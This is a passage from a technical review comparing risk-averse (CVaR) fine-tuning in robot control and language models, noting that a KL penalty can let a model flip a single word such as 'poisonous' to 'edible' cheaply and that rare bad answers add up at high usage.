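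| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Mild penalty on size, human control | Average success, with penalties before interventions | Lids pushed straight through |
| Jiang and colleagues | Position shifts only, force limits | Average success, with a force penalty | Peak contact force |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | KL penalty | Worst answers in each batch | Toxicity and sentiment scores |
| Liu and colleagues (risk-conditioned) | KL penalty | CVaR for each prompt | Harmfulness, toxicity and sentiment scores |
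| Liang and Yu | KL penalty on the whole path | Mean and CVaR | None |

Some robot systems recorded physical danger, but the systems that optimised the tail recorded only automatic scores. None of the robot experiments trains a capped correction on the CVaR of forces or damage. Jiang and colleagues' set-up would suit such a test because its reward already includes force.

The bounds also have different units. A robot's cap is a distance or an angle at each step, while a KL penalty adds up over a whole answer. Like the KL budgets discussed earlier, it lets a model concentrate its divergence on one choice, which here can be a single word. Suppose the reference continues "This mushroom is" with "poisonous" 90% of the time and "edible" 10% of the time. Reversing these odds costs only

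0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats,

even if every other word stays the same. KL divergence doesn't measure how much the meaning changes, just as a distance in centimetres doesn't show whether a hand will hit a wall.

The choice of α also matters more when a system is heavily used. An answer that occurs once in a thousand responses makes up only 1% of the worst tenth, so training at α = 0.1 gives it little weight, but a model that answers a million prompts a day would produce it about a thousand times a day.
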